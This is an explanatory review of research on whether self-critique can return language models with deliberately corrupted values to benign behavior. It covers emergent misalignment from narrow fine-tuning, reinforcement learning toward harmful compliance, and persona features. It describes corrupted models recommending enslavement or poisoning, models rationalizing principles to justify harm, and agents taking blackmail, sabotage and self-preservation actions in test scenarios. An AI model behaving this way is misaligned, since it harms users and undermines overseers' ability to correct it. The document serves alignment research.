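# Does Self-Critique Return Models With Deliberately Corrupted Values to Benign Behavior?

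## How a model's values are corrupted and how it criticizes itself

In self-critique, a language model evaluates its own output, usually against written principles, and then either revises the output or is trained further on the evaluation. AI developers have used self-critique since 2022 to make chatbots less harmful, starting from cooperative models. Its effect on a corrupted model, one that researchers have deliberately given harmful values or habits, is less clear. Such a model might identify the harm in its answers and return to benign behavior. It might instead justify the answers, or write better ones without changing how it behaves on other tasks. Few experiments corrupt a model and then have it critique itself, so most of the evidence comes from studies of either corruption or self-critique alone.

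Researchers can corrupt a model's values by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, which means giving it a short extra round of training on a small dataset of ordinary health questions paired with dangerous answers. In an example from *Concept Influence* (2026), the reply to a question about losing weight "super fast" recommends near-starvation and diet pills bought online. After this training, the model also gives harmful answers outside medicine. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) records that one such model, asked what to do about a husband the user has had enough of, suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

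Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, showed a model of this kind its own answers to 350 questions and asked it to predict how an independent safety evaluator would score each one, from 1 (entirely harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). A separate model acted as the judge and supplied the scores for comparison. The corrupted model rated its harmful answers too low and its harmless ones too high, though Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that this may be no more than a pull toward the middle of the scale. In another test, the model saw its own answer beside an alternative and chose the one it would be more likely to produce. When its own answer was highly harmful and the alternative harmless, it chose its own 88% of the time. It could pick out harmful answers as typical of itself and still underrate their harm. The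 researchers did not ask the model to revise anything or train it on its ratings, so their experiment covers only corruption and self-judgment.

### Four ways to corrupt a model

The quickest way to corrupt a model's values is to put a harmful persona in its prompt. A persona is the character a model plays, as shown in its consistent traits, tone and apparent values. Researchers use the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, to tell the model to act as an evil assistant. Its answers change for as long as the instruction stays there, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Recovery from this kind of corruption proves little about recovery from other kinds, because deleting the instruction is enough to restore the ordinary assistant.

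Narrow fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and its effects spread beyond the training task. Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI, with several colleagues, discovered this by accident and published it in February 2025. They had collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole. The examples didn't label the code as insecure or mention harming or ruling people. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on these examples and asked it open questions unrelated to programming. Some of the answers recommended enslaving humanity or poisoning a spouse. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave clearly misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20% of the time and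 to a larger set 5.9% of the time. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans described three comparisons that helped the team narrow down the cause. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on the same insecure code produced almost none when the user had asked for it and given a reason, such as teaching. A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, also gave almost no misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests. Being willing to help with harmful requests therefore seems to be different from tending to volunteer harm.

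The teaching comparison is less clear-cut than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples and found substantial misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for harmful behavior that is absent in ordinary tests but returns when the prompt resembles the corrupting data.

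The size of the effect varies with the model and the data. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code, while Evans reported higher rates in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Bad advice in plain language corrupts models more strongly than bad code. Quanta Magazine reported that researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical or financial advice and got malicious answers 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, found the effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than cartoonishly wrong advice. Even data with little meaning can corrupt a model. Betley's team prompted a model to be evil, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned on the lists without that instruction. The lists contained numbers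 with bad associations, such as 666, and misalignment appeared when the test questions imitated their format.

However, a misalignment rate near 5% is weak evidence that a model has taken on a malicious character. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, neither of them malicious. The usual scoring still counted 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned. Even at a rate of 20% or 40%, most answers are not malicious, and the same weights may produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a sound criticism of it on the next.

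Researchers can also train a model to adopt a whole malicious character, so the harmful traits are the aim of the training rather than a by-product.

The remaining method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights toward answers that earn a high score. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each harmful request in the training set, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored them for harmful compliance, and trained the model toward the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. The model initially refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but it gave a plan after four rounds of training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when they were phrased as math problems. On new requests phrased that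 way, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps, but it barely changed when the same requests were worded plainly.

Rewarding compliance may produce a model close to the jailbroken one in Betley's comparison, which was willing to comply with harmful requests but not otherwise malicious. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate advice or vulnerable code, it also became misaligned on unrelated questions.

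### The persona selection hypothesis

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation of why narrow training spreads. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate a great many characters: real people, fictional villains, robots from films. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. A wrong answer to a medical question is more probable from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a competent and honest one. In the notation of probability,

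P(character | answers) ∝ P(answers | character) × P(character),

so thousands of wrong answers shift the weight toward malicious characters, and a malicious character behaves badly on other subjects too.

Evans gives much the same account but points out that a model that was malicious only when writing code would fit the training data just as well. He suggests that the change is general because no example in the data discourages it. This fits a result from Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which do discourage it. The misalignment largely disappeared from standard tests but came back when the prompt asked for answers in the format of code.

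Evidence from inside the models also supports this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into features. Strengthening one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the corrupted models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that in pretraining text this feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. If corruption mostly selects a character that was already there, the benign Assistant is probably still there too, which is consistent with how easily benign fine-tuning reverses the measured misalignment.

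Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the hypothesis is, and some results are hard to reconcile with it. Weckauff and colleagues asked their corrupted models whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted them better. The model trained on bad medical advice nearly always chose the misaligned description. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though, for more than 90% of the questions, the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. A single malicious character would probably describe itself more consistently, unless it was lying.

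Bastos Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that the training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart and to play any of them consistently. They test this by having models fill in a questionnaire on moral attitudes while playing different roles, and measuring how much the answers vary between roles and within each role. The difference between the two explanations matters for self-critique because a model that has switched characters may be able to switch back, while one that can no longer play a character consistently has less of a stable character to return to.

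### Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-known form of self-critique comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which describes an attempt at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead of relying on those labels, a model judges outputs against a constitution, which is a set of written principles.

1. The researchers give a helpful model a prompt designed to draw out harm and sample an answer. In their example the user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
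2. They ask the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might break the law.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking. Critique and revision then repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The team collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.
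4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
5. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a separate pretrained one, reads both alongside a principle and chooses between options A and B. The probabilities it gives the two letters, rescaled to add up to one, become the label for that pair.
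6. The labels, together with human judgments of helpfulness, train a preference model that can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then moves the assistant toward answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

People who compared the finished models in conversation found them less harmful than models trained on human feedback. However, Bai and colleagues noted that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, and that large models did nearly as well when told to revise without a critique. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the request to rewrite.

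Two features of the design limit what it can show about corrupted models. First, the fine-tuning in step 4 starts from a pretrained model and trains a new assistant on revisions written by the one that gave the harmful answers. The procedure does not repair the original assistant.

The starting assistant was also helpful and not malicious. Human feedback had trained it to be useful but not to refuse, and it did harm because users asked for it. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, also not trained to refuse. It scored 7% for misalignment because of bad answers in a few narrow areas, and it showed no general malice until they fine-tuned it on wrong advice. A helpful-only model has learned to comply with requests, including a request to remove the harm from an answer. The success of constitutional AI is therefore good evidence that a compliant model can criticize itself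 on request, but much weaker evidence about a model whose training has pushed it toward harm.

Researchers still use the 2022 method of critique, revision and fine-tuning on the revised answers, as in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), but training on a constitution now often works differently. Khursheed and colleagues first trained their model on synthetic documents describing the rules, then on answers it had written with the constitution in view. They finished with reinforcement learning, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the model being trained, checked each answer against the constitution.

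### What critique changes and who the critic is

*Reflect* (2026) presents a method in which a model criticizes and revises its response under a constitution while its weights stay fixed, so the critique changes only that answer. The paper also reports a run on 500 prompts written to provoke harm, with "harmlessness" replaced by "harmfulness" in the principles. The tone became more combative, but the model did not comply with the truly harmful requests. This is the reverse of the case at issue here, because the model was uncorrupted and the constitution was partly harmful. The result suggests that written principles do not easily override a model's training.

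Some procedures let a model rewrite its own system prompt, which affects later conversations for as long as the new prompt is in use. In others, several models criticize one another's answers and settle on a joint decision. That decision can be benign even if one of the models remains corrupted.

Only training on the critiques changes the weights. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, does this during the corrupting training itself. A small Qwen model learns a code-hacking task and at intervals faces the question "Is my motive, reasoning, and result ethical?" An answer that fails the check becomes a negative example, paired with an ethical alternative, and the model trains on both goals at once:

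L = L_task + λ · L_alignment, with λ = 0.1.

The first term rewards learning the hacking task. The second uses direct preference optimization to make the ethical answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The small λ keeps the ethical signal from outweighing the hacking task.

It also matters whether the critic is the corrupted model itself, an uncorrupted copy of it, or another model. In Kolář's algorithm, the model under training does the judging. The frozen copy mentioned in the abstract sounds like an uncorrupted critic, but it serves only as a fixed reference point for the preference training. If an uncorrupted critic steers a corrupted model back to benign behavior, the experiment shows that outside supervision works. The corrupted model has to be its own critic for the experiment to show whether it retains anything that can guide it back.

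There are three main views of what happens when a corrupted model critiques itself. The first is that critique recovers good values the model still holds, leading to correction, a change toward benign behavior that also holds on new questions and in new contexts. Kolář's argument fits this view, but it requires the model to be ethical to begin with. The second is that reflection serves whatever values the model has, so a corrupted model will rationalize, producing reasons for what it was already disposed to do. Howe and Carroll saw something like this when they placed a safety constitution in the prompt of their retrained Llama model, which increasingly twisted the principles to justify harmful answers. The third is that self-correction changes a model's answers but not its values. The nearest evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who used no self-critique but gave models corrupted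 by insecure code up to 10,000 examples of ordinary good behavior. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string.

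## The view that critique recovers good values the model still holds

On this view, a model learns what people count as harmful during pretraining, because internet text contains many debates about ethics, content moderation rules and safety guidelines. Corruption involves far less training. A few thousand examples of insecure code pushed GPT-4o toward certain kinds of answers, but nothing in them required it to forget what harm is. If that knowledge survives, the model may use it when a constitution tells it to choose the less harmful of two answers, and training on those choices may bring the knowledge back into its ordinary answers.

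Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, developed an explicit version of this idea to explain a puzzle about uncorrupted models. In RLAIF a model trains on its own judgments, so its only new information is the short text of the constitution. It is unclear why a model that can already identify harmful answers would give them, and the judgments of a model that can't should be worthless as training data. Young proposes that a model's internal representations contain more information about human values than its default answers use, that the constitution retrieves this information, and that training connects it to the model's outputs.

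### Young's linear model

Young describes each answer by a vector h, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity as it responds to a prompt. Three directions in the space of these vectors matter:

- v* is the safety direction. The true safety of an answer is ⟨h, v*⟩ plus random noise. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is larger the further h extends along v*.
- w is the generation direction. The higher ⟨h, w⟩ is, the more likely the model is to give the answer.
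- v_c is the constitution direction. When the model compares two answers under constitution c, it tends to prefer the one with the higher ⟨h, v_c⟩.

Preference training treats ⟨h, v_c⟩ as a reward and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy under those terms multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(⟨h, v_c⟩/β) and rescales the results. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the new generation direction is

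w' = w + λv_c, with λ = 1/β.

A weaker penalty means a larger shift toward the constitution direction. For small λ, the expected safety of the model's answers changes by about

λ⟨Σ_w v_c, v*⟩,

where Σ_w is the covariance of h over the answers the model currently gives. Training therefore helps if, among those answers, the ones the constitution favors also tend to be the safer ones. When the components of h vary equally and independently, the condition is simply ⟨v_c, v*⟩ > 0, which means that the constitution direction must lie within a right angle of the safety direction.

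Young also gives a reason to expect a model to judge better than it generates. Next-token prediction shapes w across a whole corpus, and only a small fraction η of that text concerns values, so ⟨w, v*⟩ is near η. A constitution addresses values directly, so Young assumes that ⟨v_c, v*⟩ is close to 1, but deliberate corruption puts this assumption in doubt.

In the paper's toy example, h has two components and the safety direction is v* = (1, 0). The model starts with w = (0.1, 0.995), whose cosine with v* is 0.1, so it is nearly indifferent between harmful and harmless answers. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.) A good constitution has v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305), or about (0.63, 0.78) after rescaling to length one, and its cosine with v* is 0.63. A harmful constitution with v_c = (−0.8, 0.6)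 instead produces (−0.7, 1.595), whose cosine with v* is about −0.40, so the model now favors unsafe answers.

Young proves that such harmful constitutions exist if the pretraining text contains both prosocial and antisocial material and if some prompt can activate the direction that the antisocial material left behind. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that such a prompt exists, which Young considers plausible. The constitution needn't look malicious. Young suggests that principles favoring "edginess", "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might point away from safety without anyone noticing.

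Even a perfect constitution, with v_c = v*, is limited by how well h captures safety. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the part of it that h captures, and let σ_S be the standard deviation of safety across answers. When the model chooses between two answers, its choice is on average (1 − ρ)σ_S/√π less safe than an all-knowing judge's. At ρ = 0.8, that is about 0.11 standard deviations. Young expects ρ to grow with model size and cites experiments with Google's PaLM 2, in which alignment quality fell by 4% when a smaller version did the labeling and by another 11% with a still smaller one. Corruption could therefore do damage in a way the toy example leaves out, by making the model represent harm less accurately, which would lower ρ and leave less for any constitution to retrieve.

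Young reports no new experiments, and the model can't predict from a constitution's wording which direction the constitution will activate. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, come closer to testing the geometry. They trained four base models on single values from Anthropic's constitution, 49 in all, and measured how each one changed the models' adherence to 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. Similarity between value vectors taken from the models' activations predicted these side effects moderately well (rank correlation 0.45), while similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicted them (0.05). Values seem to correspond roughly to directions, but the text of a principle poorly predicts what training on it will do. Liu and colleagues did not study corrupted models.

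### The same model after corruption

The following example extends Young's model to deliberate corruption, which the paper does not do. Suppose harmful fine-tuning has turned the generation direction to w = (−0.6, 0.8), but the language model's judgment direction under a benign constitution is still (0.95, 0.31). One round of training with λ = 1 gives (0.35, 1.11) and raises the cosine with safety from −0.6 to about 0.30. If the corruption has also turned the judgment direction, to (−0.8, 0.6), the same round gives (−1.4, 1.4) and lowers the cosine to about −0.71.

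| Case | w | v_c | w + v_c | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young's example, good constitution | (0.1, 0.995) | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Young's example, harmful constitution | (0.1, 0.995) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.595) | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Illustration: corrupted generation, intact judgment | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.95, 0.31) | (0.35, 1.11) | −0.60 | 0.30 |
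| Illustration: corrupted generation and judgment | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−1.4, 1.4) | −0.60 | −0.71 |

The two corrupted cases can use the same constitution, word for word, and differ only in how the model applies it. The main question is therefore whether corruption affects the model's judgment as well as its generation.

Even with intact judgment, the outcome depends on the amount of training. The cosine becomes positive only when λ exceeds 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. A lighter round would leave the model less harmful but still inclined toward harm. A second full round would raise the cosine to about 0.68 if the judgment direction stayed the same. Young warns that this direction, which the constitution activates, could drift when developers repeat RLAIF, because the trained model becomes the next judge.

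In an intermediate case, the corrupted model judges exactly as it generates, so v_c = w. The update then gives 2w, which keeps the same direction but doubles the strength of the model's preference for harmful answers.

The covariance term also requires a corrupted model's answers to vary in harmfulness. If they were all about equally harmful, there would be no safer answer to select under the constitution, and a round of training would barely change expected safety. Models with emergent misalignment usually meet this requirement, since most of their answers are still harmless, but a model trained to play a thoroughly malicious character might not.

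### Whether corruption spares judgment

Several experiments suggest that a model's representation of harm is at least partly separate from its behavior. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined internal activity at two points in a prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting markers, requests clustered by whether the model refused. The researchers then asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no.

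In the result most relevant to corruption, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm. This is good evidence for the recovery view, but only for a model that merely complies with harmful requests, like the jailbroken one in Betley's comparison. The signal also concerned the user's request, whereas a model critiquing itself has to evaluate its own answer.

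*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* adds causal evidence from experiments in which researchers set to zero the weights that most supported harmful answers, at most about 0.001% of the model. Jailbreaks then produced far less harmful content, yet the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. When the researchers removed a similar set of weights before narrow fine-tuning, the models still learned the narrow bad behavior but showed less misalignment elsewhere. If generating harm and understanding it rely on different weights, corruption could change what a model generates without damaging its understanding of harm, though the experiments don't show that ordinary corruption is this selective.

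Training a model to give wrong answers can also leave its knowledge of the right ones intact. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on wrong but harmless answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterward the model answered open questions wrongly but still assigned higher probability to the right answers in multiple-choice tests. It also became broadly misaligned. As the arithmetic answers in the training data became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

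In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one false fact at a time. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to measure how strongly the model still represented the true version as true. The strength of this surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96, excluding one outlier. When the training data described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model believed it more deeply and, for 11 of the 12 facts, became less misaligned.

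These results fit poorly with a simple version of the recovery view. The models still knew the truth, as the view requires, but those that retained the most knowledge of it behaved worst. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the conflict between what a model believes and what it says causes the misalignment. If so, a critique that brought the model's statements back into line with its beliefs might remove the cause, but they did not test this, and beliefs about facts may work differently from values.

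A model can also recognize harm without objecting to it. A malicious character could correctly identify the more harmful of two answers and then choose it. In Young's model, v_c stands for what the language model prefers when it applies the constitution, so correction requires an intact concept of harm, but that concept alone is not enough. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that corrupted models' ratings of their own harmfulness tracked their measured harmfulness, which is evidence that the models recognize harm, not that they object to it.

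### Reactivating the helpful assistant

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up to the work that found the toxic persona feature, gives more direct evidence that something benign survives. It examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most after training on bad advice. OpenAI added each one back while the corrupted models answered questions, and several reduced misalignment.

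Restoring the feature that had lost the most activity worked best. It brought misaligned answers below 1% in every corrupted model tested, with incoherent answers also below 1%. OpenAI named this the "assistant persona" feature. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In web text, it is most active on explanatory writing like that found in consumer advice.

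Suppressing many of these assistant features in the original model did little to make it misaligned, whereas adjusting the toxic persona features could make a model more or less misaligned. OpenAI concluded that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the toxic features and weakens the assistant features, and a repair could reverse either change.

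Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning suppressed features related to refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening one such feature in a Llama model corrupted with bad medical advice cut its misalignment rate from 22.92% to 1.67%. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty in a Gemma model cut its rate from 27.50% to 1.25%. Models corrupted with bad security advice were harder to repair.

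These experiments mainly restored the assistant role. The strongest features in OpenAI's list concern answering questions and giving advice, and turning up the assistant feature made answers clearer, more neutral and more practical. If good behavior is part of that role, a model can regain it without drawing on any moral knowledge. This fits the persona selection hypothesis somewhat better than Young's view that a constitution retrieves values, although a constitution could plausibly work by cueing that role.

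In both studies, the researchers chose the feature and turned it up themselves. Neither study had a corrupted model criticize itself. An experiment could measure the assistant feature while a corrupted model reads a constitution and judges its own answers. If the feature stayed suppressed, self-critique might be unable to reach the benign persona even if it still exists in the weights.

Models can also draw on malicious characters learned in pretraining. The models' pretraining data is undisclosed, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment. They found stories and descriptions of villains, manipulation and domination. Strengthening one of these features in an uncorrupted Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. This supports the premise of Young's theorem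 on harmful constitutions, because the material for a harmful judgment direction appears to be in the model before anyone corrupts it.

The original character may also not survive intact. In the role-playing questionnaire that Bastos Costa and Vicente used, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Narrow fine-tuning therefore accounts for part of the loss of nuance even when the data is harmless, and the insecure code added to it. A model could retain a usable idea of the helpful assistant and still apply a constitution more crudely than before. The steering experiments wouldn't reveal this, because they counted only clearly misaligned or incoherent answers.

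### Training on reasons

If a constitution brings back a broad understanding of values, then training a model on explanations should change it more than training it on good conduct alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

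A smaller and different dataset did equally well. In its conversations, the user faces a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The team produced the data partly by self-critique. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a response, reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. Training on the rewritten advice reduced the rate in the agent scenarios to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite.

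This is some of the best evidence for the recovery view. Claude Sonnet 4 acted badly in a fifth of the agent scenarios, but training on data from its own revisions under a constitution nearly eliminated the behavior. Its judgment in conversation was evidently better than its conduct as an agent, similar to Young's gap between judgment and generation. However, nobody had deliberately corrupted the model, including the judgment it used to critique itself. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the bad conduct mostly to safety training that used ordinary chats and did not cover agents using tools. Filling a gap in a model's training is easier than reversing training that pushed it toward harm.

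After training on documents about the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", a sign that they had not fully adopted the new values as their own. A model can evidently learn what a character believes without completely identifying with that character.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that prior explanations strongly affect what a model learns from examples. They trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained a liking for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another on documents that explained it by the cheeses' association with America. Both copies then received identical training on cheese preferences. The first came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The researchers also trained two Qwen models on documents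 explaining why an AI should not cling to its own survival, followed by examples of good conduct. This reduced harmful actions in agent tests from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, much more than either the documents or the examples did alone.

The cheese experiment suggests that a set of benign revisions may generalize widely in a corrupted model if the model connects them with good reasons. But if corruption has taught the model to produce benign text for some other reason, such as pleasing an evaluator, the same revisions could strengthen that reason instead.

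OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favorable result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action, including explanations of why they rejected the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about systems that misbehaved. The two models differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic chat and agent tests. The experiment included no later safety training. Li and colleagues also found that documents achieved little without examples of good conduct, so explanations seem to help most when a model is also trained to act on them.

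### A basin of attraction around good values

A more general argument is that a model can recover if its values are close enough to good ones that reflection improves them. Proponents compare this to a basin of attraction, a region from which a system settles toward the same point, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. If corruption leaves a model inside the basin, repeated self-critique should bring it back to good values.

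The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential version of this argument for corrigible agents, which help their overseers correct them. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences will persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want its approximation to improve. A range of nearby imperfect starting points therefore leads toward the same result.

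For the argument to apply to self-critique, the model must accept that its current values may be wrong and care about what people would want instead. Each revision must also remove more errors than it introduces. In Young's model, this means the constitution direction must stay near safety or move closer to it each round. A model that gives bad medical advice but still wants its mistakes corrected could meet these requirements. A model that has come to see correction as an obstacle would be outside the basin, even if it could recite the constitution well.

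Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, questioned how broad the basin is in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. Dai argues that the overseer may have distorted values too. People can give too much weight to the ideology of their time. They can also have bad preferences about how their values should change, such as wanting to avoid arguments against their moral beliefs or preferring advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI would serve those preferences. For the overseer and the AI together to end up with good values, there must be a broad basin around people's true values as well as around corrigibility, and Dai asks how anyone could find out whether there is.

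One commenter replied that the basin is probably "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". The commenter argued that people are more often wrong about specific values than about broad principles of learning and reasoning, and that someone with sound principles can use them to find the other mistakes. Dai answered that this requires a degree of care that humanity shows little sign of taking, and generously estimated that three people worked full-time on the relevant philosophical questions. Without such care, Dai argued, a good outcome would depend on the basin happening to be thick in every dimension. Another commenter doubted that there is a single stable outcome, since a series of individually reasonable changes could lead to several different ones.

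Philosophers have a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting moral principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares constitutional AI with this method. Critics such as R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt objected that someone who starts with prejudices may only make them more systematic. Defenders reply that people should first discard judgments formed in haste or out of self-interest, then test the rest against independent knowledge, such as psychology and social science.

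Brophy considers the fixed constitution a shortcoming of constitutional AI because the model's judgments can't lead to revisions of the principles that shape them. For a corrupted model, this rigidity could be an advantage. If the model could revise its constitution, it might change the principles to fit its bad judgments, whereas a fixed text remains a standard for correcting them. The protection is limited because the model still decides what the principles require in each case. A slightly corrupted model might misread only the principles that conflict with its new habits, but those principles matter most for its recovery.

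## The view that reflection serves whatever values the model has

The second view gives a reason to doubt that a corrupted model will apply even a fixed constitution fairly. To criticize an answer, a model needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones. If corruption has changed that standard too, the model will find fault with the wrong things, and careful reflection would make it more consistent in its bad values or better at defending them.

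This argument applies in full when researchers simply ask a model to reflect on its values, because the model has to supply the standard for judging them. In constitutional AI, the researchers supply most of the standard. Bai and colleagues named the kinds of harm to look for and put worked examples of critiques and revisions in the prompt, so the model didn't have to decide for itself that harm was a fault. The argument still applies in part to critique under a detailed constitution, because bad values can affect how the model reads words such as "harmful".

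### Reflective stability

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, call a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. Researchers usually want stability so that an aligned system stays aligned. But the definition doesn't require the property to be good, so a malicious goal can be just as stable.

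Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a measure U and could replace U with a different measure, U′. It has to judge the replacement by the values it has now, so it makes the change only if

E[U | U′] > E[U | U],

where E[U | U′] is the amount of U it expects if U′ guides its later actions. An agent that values only its users' losses might expect to cause losses of 10 if it stays as it is and 1 if it becomes kind. It compares 10 with 1 and stays malicious. Better reasoning would make the two forecasts more accurate, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to prefer the 1. A model that rewrites its own system prompt faces a small version of this choice.

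The inequality can hold in special cases, such as when someone will reward the agent for changing. The argument also fails for Christiano's corrigible agents, which want their overseers to correct them, but such deference seems hard to make stable. Lucassen and colleagues note that early researchers looked for, but did not find, a set of preferences that would make an agent pursue some outside goal, leave it indifferent to being shut down, and survive self-modification. A newer proposal might work, but only if the agent's preferences generalize extremely reliably.

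### A coherent but cruel agent

The calculation takes an agent's values as given, but some philosophers believe that good enough reasoning leads any agent to moral values. The debate over this claim takes place largely within metaethical constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines as the view that any truths about what people ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, not on independent facts.

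Kantian constructivists hold that some moral commitments come with being a rational agent. In the lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), Christine Korsgaard argues that people who work out what their present values commit them to will find that they must value humanity. Humean constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think that reasoning starts from whatever attitudes culture and evolution have given a person, so someone with different attitudes could reason just as well and reach a different morality.

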